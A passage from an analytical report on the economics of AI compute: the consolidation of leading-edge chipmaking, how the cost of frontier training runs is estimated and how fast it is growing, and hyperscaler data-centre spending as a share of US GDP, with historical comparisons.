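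### How the number of leading-edge firms fell

In the early 2000s around twenty companies could make the most advanced chips. By 2021 there were two.

| Node | Date | Companies at the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001–2003 | 18 or 25, depending on the count |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–2016 | 4: Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries |
| 7 and 5 nm | 2021 | 2: TSMC and Samsung |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

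Semiconductor Engineering gives the count of 18, and Thompson and Spanuth give the 25. GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company UMC stopped work on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because costs kept rising and the return looked doubtful. Intel was late with its equivalent process but has since caught up enough to be counted as a leading-edge manufacturer again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Counting all three of these companies is generous, because Samsung's process may be an older one with a new name, and Intel began making its chips on development lines in Oregon before using its production fab in Arizona.

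Thompson and Spanuth explain the decline by the gap between costs and sales. A chipmaker has to recover the fixed cost of its plant and process from the chips it sells:

Fixed cost per chip = cost of plant and process ÷ (chips sold by the whole industry × the firm's share)

Fixed costs rose by 13% a year while the semiconductor market grew by 5%. To keep the fixed cost per chip from rising, a company's share of the market had to grow by about 7.6% a year (1.13 ÷ 1.05), and the average share can only grow if some companies leave. Over 14 years this would reduce 25 equal companies to nine. The actual number fell to four, so either some of the 25 were already in trouble or something besides fixed costs was pushing companies out. The companies were also not equal, since Intel was much larger than the rest.

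Customers widened the gap by staying with older chips. The cost per transistor may have stopped falling below about 14 or 22 nanometres, and Communications of the ACM reports that more and more chip buyers decided they did not need the newest process. Companies that stopped competing at the leading edge also lost pricing power. TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13% between 2014 and 2019, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*, while it fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at China's SMIC.

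TSMC was able to keep making leading-edge chips partly because it has many customers. A company that makes only its own chips is left with idle fab capacity when they sell badly, but TSMC can fill that capacity with another customer's orders. It also spreads the cost of each new process over Apple, Nvidia, AMD and many others.

Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if the trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They gave this as a reason to expect the trends to change, and demand for AI has since changed one of them. TSMC's revenue has grown by about 25% a year since 2021, more than twice as fast as the cost of a fab. The financial pressure that drove companies out has therefore eased, at least for TSMC. If capital were the only barrier, new competitors should now be appearing.

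### Is the barrier capital or know-how?

The main alternative explanation is accumulated know-how. A company learns to make advanced chips by making many of them, finding out why some fail and adjusting hundreds of steps that affect one another. A newcomer with enough money can buy the machines, but it still has to learn how to use them together.

Intel fell behind in leading-edge chips despite its money and decades of experience. It spent $183 billion on research and fabs in a decade, yet its 10-nanometre process arrived in 2019, more than two years late. An analyst quoted by Semiconductor Engineering blamed the delay on Intel's attempt to suit both its own products and outside customers with a single process. Intel then made too little use of EUV machines at the next node and had more delays.

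Memory chips also provide some evidence that the cost of plant isn't the only reason so few companies dominate the industry. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimates that the smallest cost-effective fab for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, makes 100,000 wafers a month. That was about 6% of world capacity, which would leave room for about 16 companies with one fab each, but there are only three major ones. ASML is stronger evidence, because it invests just 5% of its revenue in plant, so the cost of plant can't explain its monopoly.

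Subsidised newcomers are a more direct test of whether money can buy the know-how, though an imperfect one. China's SMIC has had heavy state support and has made chips of about the 7-nanometre class. American export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, so it has to print the same layer several times with older ones, a method Deloitte describes as effective but much slower and more expensive. SMIC's results are therefore weak evidence either way, since it can't buy the best tools at any price.

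Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022, has well over a trillion yen of government support and licensed its 2-nanometre process from IBM. It has made prototypes and aims for volume production in 2027. If it succeeds at a competitive cost, that would be good evidence that capital and a licence are enough to make leading-edge chips. Prototypes don't show this, because the difficult part is producing large numbers of working chips.

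In the United States, Intel has received subsidies, and the government took a stake of about 10% in 2025. Intel's return to the leading edge shows that public money can help a company that already has most of the expertise. Elon Musk's Terafab project is a better test of what capital can do on its own, and its backers have turned to TSMC. TSMC's chief executive confirmed the talks in October 2026 but insisted that TSMC must run any fab itself, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). The talks are at an early stage, but TSMC's condition suggests that capital alone is not enough.

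The evidence suggests that a company needs capital to reach the leading edge, but that capital alone will not get it there within a few years. The two barriers reinforce each other. A company learns by making chips in volume, but it needs customers to reach that volume, and customers prefer the manufacturer whose chips already work. GlobalFoundries is the best case for the capital explanation. It had years of experience and was owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, but it left the leading edge because it did not expect to recover the cost.

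### Few plants, many chips

The chips themselves are very widespread. Thompson and Spanuth count more than two billion personal computers in use. AI chips cost much more than ordinary ones, but even Nvidia's flagship cost only $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI, so a small company could afford a few. One leading-edge fab costs as much as about 850,000 of them.

Designing a chip also costs much less than manufacturing one. Thompson and Spanuth put the overall cost of producing a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million on a leading-edge process, or $30 million on an older one. Nvidia, Apple and many smaller companies therefore design chips without owning a fab. AI chips now cost much more to develop, but a designer still does not need $29 billion before it can start. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* notes that the design work takes a year or longer and that the largest designers employ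 tens of thousands of people.

Someone who buys a chip can use it until it wears out or becomes obsolete, but can't make more. Taking the chip apart reveals its layout but not how to manufacture it. A thief could copy the design files as easily as model weights, and could run the weights on any suitable hardware available to buy or rent, but would still need a fab to make chips from the design. The designer draws it for one particular process, using technical data from the fab, so it would need extensive reworking before anyone could make it elsewhere.

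Almost every buyer of advanced AI chips depends on the same few suppliers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says that every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories. Memory comes mainly from three companies, and the EUV machines from one. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip supply became a binding limit in 2026 on how fast companies could add computing power, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. For example, TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the equipment, but it does not expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027.

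## What it costs to train a frontier model

OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $4,000 to train in 2019, GPT-3 about $2 million in 2020 and GPT-4 about $40 million in 2023. These estimates come from a table that Epoch AI maintains. The most expensive run in the table is Grok 4's, at $500 million. The estimates cover little beyond the hardware and electricity that the final run used up. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about a hundred times the cost of Grok 4's run.

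### How to estimate the cost of a run

Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so outsiders work it out from the hardware. The method in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* treats the cost as the value that the chips lose during the run. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. The paper uses a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, at which a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The calculation has three steps:

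Price per installed chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

Value at the start of the run = price per installed chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Hardware cost of the run = value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours, and a chip is losing value at a rate of 0.322 (0.14 × ln 10) per year when the run starts. Electricity is a separate cost.

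BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, makes a good example because the research collaboration that built it published the chip-hours: 1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network by 1.23, which gives about $30,600 per installed chip. Training began in March 2022, about 1.6 years after buyers could get the chips, and by then each was worth about $18,400. The run used 133 chip-years:

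$18,400 × 133 × 0.322 = about $0.79 million

Electricity adds about $70,000, assuming each chip and its share of the server draw 0.6 kilowatts, cooling and power losses add 25%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. The total of $0.86 million is between the paper's two figures for BLOOM, $0.8 million and $0.9 million.

The true cost was probably higher than estimated. The BLOOM project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* could check its method against only one other model, Meta's OPT-175B. The method gives $0.7 million for that model, compared with $1.98 million based on its training log. The paper's 90% range for models trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. If the same range applied to Grok 4, its run could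 have cost from $150 million to $2 billion.

The alternative method, based on rental prices, gives $1.99 million for BLOOM, or about $1.71 an hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) report in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the same research, that rental-based estimates are about twice as high on average. They think the method overstates the cost for most frontier developers, which own their hardware or negotiate private terms.

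On average, chips make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%. The researchers also estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Over the whole development of each model, including experiments, staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, hardware for roughly half to two-thirds, and energy for 2–6%. The staff percentages are the least reliable, because they come from lists of contributors and a guess at how much time each person gave. Without equity, which makes up much of the pay, the staff portion drops to 19–33%.

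### Growth since 2016 and the billion-dollar forecast

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The estimate covers 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. An estimate based on hardware rental prices is almost the same, at a factor of 2.5 a year.

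The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single run, because an error that doubles every estimate leaves the rate unchanged. But the rate depends on which models are in the sample. Costs grew about threefold a year when the sample excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to guess because Google does not sell them.

The paper forecast that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. It started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023:

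$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = about $1.1 billion

With growth at 2.0 times a year the answer is about $560 million, and with 2.9 it is $2.3 billion.

Grok 4 cost more than this trend would predict. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $500 million, while the trend from GPT-4 would have reached about $300 million by July 2025. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's level, they would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. But this evidence comes from one model, and the next most expensive run in Epoch AI's table, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, cost a tenth as much as Grok 4.

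The table omits GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, but Epoch AI has estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, and GPT-4.5 probably cost much less than that.

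According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. A company can therefore release a better model without a more expensive final training run.

Developers publish little about the compute or cost of closed 2026 models, and none of these models appeared in Epoch AI's table as of December 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives a total for compute but doesn't separate training from research. An indirect estimate can be made from OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI divided that spending as it did in 2024, about $3.5 billion would have gone to the final training runs of released models, and a single run could easily have cost $1 billion, but the proportions may well have changed. The forecast looks on track,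 but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

### Four costs that people confuse

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives three costs for GPT-4. The final training run used $40 million of hardware and energy. The hardware cost rises to about $90 million when experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments are included. Buying the cluster would have cost $800 million, twenty times as much as the final run.

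The fourth figure is a developer's compute bill for a whole year, which covers every model it is working on and every customer it serves. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2024 bill at about $7 billion, using press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024, which brings research and development to $5 billion. About a tenth of that went to final runs. The share would be 12% without the adjustment and 8% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, so the assumption has little effect. A larger caveat is that the press reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, which contained projections for the last quarter.

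The two estimates for experiments differ partly because they cover different work. In the GPT-4 calculation, all the compute behind one model is 2.2 times the final run, with a range of 1.2 to 4. The OpenAI figure covers all of the company's research in 2024, when it spent ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. The GPT-4 multiplier also relies on models from 2020 to 2022, when developers may have experimented less. The tenfold ratio is the better guide for a current frontier company, although it measures spending rather than computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

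AI companies' spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of a training run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth at about 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the cost of final training runs is still growing 2.4 times a year, those runs make up a smaller share of compute spending each year.

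### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a stated training cost of $5.576 million, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek arrived at the cost:

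| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months.

The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million. A rougher check also supports the reported figure. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the main training needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million hours, each chip would have to run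 at about 35% of its standard peak speed. That is high but achievable, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, where the peak is higher.

DeepSeek's report describes the hourly price as an assumption and states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one feature of a design to see whether it helps.) The total also excludes the cost of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose output DeepSeek used for part of V3's training.

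The missing costs can be roughly estimated. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, between 10% and 23%, the total including research would be $25–58 million. Buying 2,048 H100s at the 2022 price of $34,000 each, with the usual additions for servers and networks, would have cost about $120–140 million. Neither figure contradicts DeepSeek's $5.576 million, which covers only the final run. Comparing that amount with OpenAI's $5 billion for research compute therefore greatly exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. V3 was still cheap compared with other final runs, which are the proper comparison.

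Other open developers also have trouble giving a single dollar figure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open American model, instead gives the time each stage took, though these times mostly reflect applying a recipe that already worked. The later stages needed repeated experiments to find good settings, and one that should have taken 18 hours took several days because the cluster was unstable.

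### Training costs as shares of GDP

Grok 4's run came to about 0.0016% of US GDP ($0.5 billion ÷ $31,000 billion), some 250 times smaller than the 0.4% peak of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The other costs range from about 21,000 times smaller than the two programmes to less than three times smaller:

| Cost | Amount | US GDP in that year | Share of GDP | How many times smaller than 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
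| DeepSeek-V3, final run (2024) | $5.6 million | $29 trillion | 0.00002% | 21,000 |
| GPT-4, final run (2022) | $40 million | $26 trillion | 0.00015% | 2,600 |
| Grok 4, final run (2025) | $500 million | $31 trillion | 0.0016% | 250 |
| GPT-4, purchase of the cluster (2022) | $800 million | $26 trillion | 0.003% | 130 |
| OpenAI, research and development compute (2024) | $5 billion | $29 trillion | 0.017% | 23 |
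| Anthropic, all compute (third quarter of 2026, annualised) | $40 billion | $33 trillion | 0.12% | 3.3 |
| OpenAI, all compute (2026, planned) | $50 billion | $33 trillion | 0.15% | 2.6 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its share of American GDP is only a measure of scale.

The yearly bills are the fairest comparison with the historical figures, because 0.4% covers everything each programme spent in a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills together come to about 0.27%, or two-thirds of Apollo's peak share. Google, Meta and xAI would probably take the total past 0.4%, though none of them publishes a separate bill for its AI laboratory. These bills leave out most staff costs, which the Apollo figure partly includes, but they include the cost of serving customers, whose payments more than cover it. At Anthropic, at least two-thirds of compute goes to research, training and internal use, and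 counting only that portion lowers its comparable share to about 0.08%.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so adding these bills to the hyperscalers' data centre spending would count much of the same hardware twice.

### Who can enter, who can stay and who can copy

For a newcomer training at the frontier, the purchase price of the cluster matters most. A hundred thousand H100s would have cost around $6–7 billion at 2022 prices, including servers and networks. A developer can rent them instead, but someone still has to buy them, and large customers usually commit for years. Training a respectable model well behind the frontier costs far less, and a university consortium or a small country can afford it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Olmo 3.1 at about $2.75 million and the Swiss model Apertus at about 6 million chip-hours, which would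 be $12 million at $2 per chip-hour.

To stay at the frontier, a developer must pay each year's training bill and then one several times larger the next year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment by 2030. He argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much, so regulators would have only the largest technology companies and their partners to watch.

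Anthropic has since shown that investors will lend a young company a great deal. It announced a $50 billion programme of data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, much of it provided before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly in 2026. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. So a company that isn't already rich needs investors who expect it to become so. Anthropic also has Amazon and Google as shareholders and suppliers, which fits Belfield's exception for companies partnered with the giants.

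Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is 0.3% of current US GDP, and few governments could match it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that states with little existing capacity can control how they run and deploy models, but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace. They estimate that costs grow 2 to 3.5 times a year, a wider range than the 90% interval in the paper they cite. Their conclusion would hold even if costs only doubled each year, because they would still grow about thirtyfold in five years.

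The cost of a final run is the best starting point for estimating what a copier must pay, because a copier can skip the experiments that led nowhere. The estimate should use the cost at the time of copying, which may be well below the original cost because algorithms and chips improve. It is uncertain how many experiments a copier can skip. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs suggests that copiers can skip some, but about 40% of its final-run spending was for a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, close to OpenAI's 10%, though this understates the true share because the total still includes the research behind those models. A copier with a share that low would have to budget several times the cost of its final run.

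## Data-centre spending as a share of GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their computing in other companies' data centres. The largest fleets belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, known as the hyperscalers. Together they spent $207–210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. The higher figure comes from Fitzgerald, who calculates an 84% increase from a year earlier. The two totals use different figures for Amazon, probably because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are a way of buying equipment on credit.

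| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Share of US GDP | Estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | 0.67% | $285 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.61% | $255 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | 0.52% | $250 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.42% | $195 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | $985 billion |

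The guidance comes from the companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the $220 billion figure when he presented the third-quarter results (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's finance chief gave analysts the $170 billion figure (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That was $5 billion less than in July, because suppliers had delivered capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*).

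The companies have not given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The estimates in the table come from Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35290, June 2026) and are based on each company's contracts, leases and capacity targets. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their 2026 spending plans, so the estimates may be low. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

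The GDP figure in these shares is about $33 trillion. US GDP was running at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), a series on the Federal Reserve's data service. It grew at an annual rate of 7.9% before inflation adjustment in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *United States* (2026), and 6.2% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Assuming 5.5% for the two quarters in between:

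$31.1 trillion × 1.055^(2/4) × 1.079^(1/4) × 1.062^(1/4) = about $33.0 trillion

If the assumed rate is wrong by two percentage points, the 2.2% changes by only about 0.02 points. The numerator is far less certain.

### Which spending to count

Some of the $730 billion has little to do with AI. Amazon's budget also pays for robots and satellites. Fitzgerald puts the capex of its cloud business, AWS, at $51.1 billion for the third quarter. That is 65% of his total for Amazon, although he gives the share as 73%. If AWS accounts for 65–73% of Amazon's capex over the whole year, $59–77 billion is left for everything else Amazon builds. A cruder way to remove ordinary spending from all four budgets is to subtract the roughly $150 billion the companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom.

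Some of the money also goes to data centres outside the United States, which matters much more when measuring what the country is building than when measuring what its companies are committing.

However, the four-company total leaves out several large builders. Wachter and Wachter put Oracle's 2026 capex at $65 billion. They also count a combined $38 billion in 2025 for xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, and four "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI chips. If this combined spending doubled in 2026, as it nearly did for the five big companies in the paper, it would come to about $75 billion. Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' capex does not count anything twice, because a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud records the payment as an operating expense.

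These adjustments give three estimates:

| | Calculation | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: new spending by the four companies inside the US | ($730 billion − $150 billion) × 0.75 | $435 billion | 1.3% |
| Middle: AI spending by American companies anywhere | $730 billion − $150 billion + $65 billion + $75 billion | $720 billion | 2.2% |
| High: all capex, at the top of the guidance | $740 billion + $65 billion + $75 billion | $880 billion | 2.7% |

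The low estimate assumes that a quarter of the spending is abroad, which is a guess. But the result is close to the figure from Klein's US investment data, where third-quarter spending was 1.2 points of GDP above its long-run average. In the middle estimate the deductions and additions almost cancel, so the simple 2.2% is a reasonable figure to use.

Imported chips complicate the claim that AI is driving economic growth. When an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. The purchase adds nothing to GDP until someone uses the chips. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) therefore describes the net contribution of AI investment as more modest than the spending suggests. This does not affect spending as a share of GDP, which compares the size of the spending with the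 size of the economy, whether or not the spending counts towards GDP.

At 2.2% of GDP, AI spending is more than five times the 0.4% that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached. The low estimate is also higher than NASA's total spending at its peak, which was 0.8%. The gap is wider for plant alone, because the historical figures include wages, research and rockets, while capex excludes most of that. About 73% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plant. If the proportion was the same in its peak year, plant spending that year was 0.3% of GDP. The hyperscalers are spending about seven times that share.

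### Railways and telecoms

Private investment booms are a closer parallel than government programmes. Published estimates of investment in American railways in the late nineteenth century range from 2.4% to 6% of GDP, mostly because they cover different lengths of time. The analyst Paul Kedrosky used 6%, which is about right for the peak year. Justin Fox of Bloomberg, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), combined a 1960 history of investment in transport and utilities with modern estimates of historical GDP, and found that railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s. It came close to 6% near the start of that period and fell to 0.3% in the depression after 1893.

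AI spending in 2026 is near the railway average, but it has not lasted nearly as long. Twenty years at 2.4% add up to 48% of one year's GDP. For AI, the shares from 2024 to 2027 add up to about 7.5%, using Wachter and Wachter's five-company totals and their forecast for 2027. (Their own share for 2027 is 3.4%, but they assumed that GDP would grow 3% a year before inflation adjustment. With faster growth it is about 3.2%.)

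Telecoms investment peaked around 2000 at 1% of GDP in Kedrosky's estimate and about 1.5% in Wachter and Wachter's. AI investment has passed both figures. Fox warns that telecoms was only part of that boom, because other businesses were also buying computers and software. Investment in all information-processing equipment and software reached 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000. It was 4.4% in mid-2025, when AI investment already exceeded 1% of GDP.

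That last comparison suggests AI partly displaced other technology spending. Between 2023 and 2025, AI data-centre investment rose by about 1% of GDP in the estimate Fox used, while the official category rose by only 0.4% of GDP. The official investment figures include imports, contrary to Fox, who attributed the gap mainly to their exclusion. Displacement is a likelier cause, along with spending abroad and on buildings, which the official category leaves out.

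### How long the assets last

Railways and fibre-optic cable outlasted the companies that paid for them. Fox notes that Americans still use fibre from the late 1990s and some railway infrastructure from 1873. He doubts that Nvidia chips bought in 2025 will be of much use even a decade later.

Alphabet's accounts show that most of its spending on technical infrastructure buys short-lived equipment. In the third quarter, about 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Wachter and Wachter assume that servers and chips last only four years. The assumed lifespan affects reported profits, because spreading a server's cost over six years instead of four cuts the annual expense by a third.

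If all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion of the $730 billion for 2026 will go on equipment. Replacing that equipment would cost $79 billion a year if it lasts six years and $119 billion a year if it lasts four. Replacing the buildings, which last 20 years, would add about $13 billion a year. Replacing one year's purchases would therefore take 0.3–0.4% of GDP every year, about the share the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. A hyperscaler that stops buying chips will have little worth renting out after five or six years, whereas a railway that stopped investing in 1890 still had its track in 1900. High capital costs therefore keep out companies that cannot afford to keep replacing their equipment, as well as those that cannot afford the initial investment.

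### Revenue, cash and borrowing

Alphabet and Meta, like Amazon and Microsoft, put a larger share of their revenue into capex than TSMC does, and three of the four companies are spending more cash than they earn:

| | Capex ÷ revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38–39% | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | about 41% | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
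| Microsoft | 49% | Positive in the quarter |
| Meta | 54% | −$2.1 billion in the quarter |

Alphabet's ratio uses its chief executive's statement that revenue is running at half a trillion dollars a year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had capex of $51.1 billion and revenue of $46.0 billion, so its capex was 111% of revenue. Capex for Amazon as a whole peaked at 17.5% of revenue in 1999, near the end of the dot-com bubble.

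Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) puts Meta's operating cash at $32.79 billion and its capex at $34.91 billion. The shortfall was Meta's first since it went public in 2012, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026). Alphabet's shortfall also had other causes, including a European fine and a stock of its own AI chips that it plans to sell.

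A company can be very profitable and still run out of cash, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. In the same quarter, Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%. Over twelve months, its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment and had to cover the difference from savings, lenders or investors. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

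The companies are also taking on obligations that do not yet appear in their capex. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not started. Together these total more than five times its capex for 2026, although they extend over several years and include energy and goods for resale. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026.

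Meta's reported capex understates how much construction it has started, because it has found ways to pay later or have others pay. It owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. It also plans to sell a new class of shares without voting rights.

### What the investment implies, and the case that it is too much

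Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what managers expect. A company that builds data centres loses money unless later profits cover the cost, so the investment makes sense only if AI capital has become much more productive. In their model, the profit-maximising amount of AI capital is proportional to its productivity, so if productivity doubles, that amount doubles too.

Two amounts then give the answer. The five companies (the hyperscalers and Oracle) invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their AI capital wore out each year, and they were only replacing it, they had $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest $2,452 billion, including forecasts. Suppose productivity has risen by a factor B. The companies must replace a quarter of the old stock, enlarge the stock to B times its former size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining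 years:

$2,452 billion ÷ $620 billion = 0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B

B = (3.95 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = about 2.7

This factor applies only to the AI sector, which produced around 3% of output before the boom. If nothing else changes, it raises GDP by about 5 percentage points by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect task by task and expected a productivity gain of about 0.7 points over ten years.

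Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. If both jumps occur, cumulative growth reaches 58 points and AI makes up 39% of the economy. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the range illustrates what could happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

The factor of 2.7 is less arbitrary and does not depend heavily on the forecast for 2027; it would be 2.4 if spending that year only matched 2026. But the model requires capital and productivity to rise by the same factor, so 2.7 measures how much the companies are building. It would be the same if they were building out of enthusiasm or fear of a rival. The paper acknowledges that its method identifies the productivity gain managers believe in, which may not be the gain that has occurred.

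Wachter and Wachter also describe two ways the companies could be overbuilding. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were about fibre in the late 1990s. If customers then refuse to pay for more AI, share prices will fall and some borrowers may go bankrupt. Or each company's spending may be sensible while the total is too large, because in a race where the winner takes most of the market, every competitor invests as if it might win, and they cannot all win. To test this second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The factor was still 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that each company is making a large bet by itself, but not whether the bets will be profitable.

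Sales so far are evidence against overbuilding. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at AWS and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft reported that demand still exceeded supply. The hyperscalers are short of capacity, whereas companies laying fibre in the 1990s often built before they had customers.

But some of that demand depends on the same boom. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 forecast for Amazon partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of its Trainium chips. Both customers have relied on investors' money to grow, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors. Meta, which is building its own data centres, is among AWS's new customers. If investors stopped funding the AI developers, the hyperscalers would lose revenue just as they were paying for new capacity. Strong sales show that the chips are in use now, but are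 weaker evidence that customers will still be paying for them in 2030.

### Who pays

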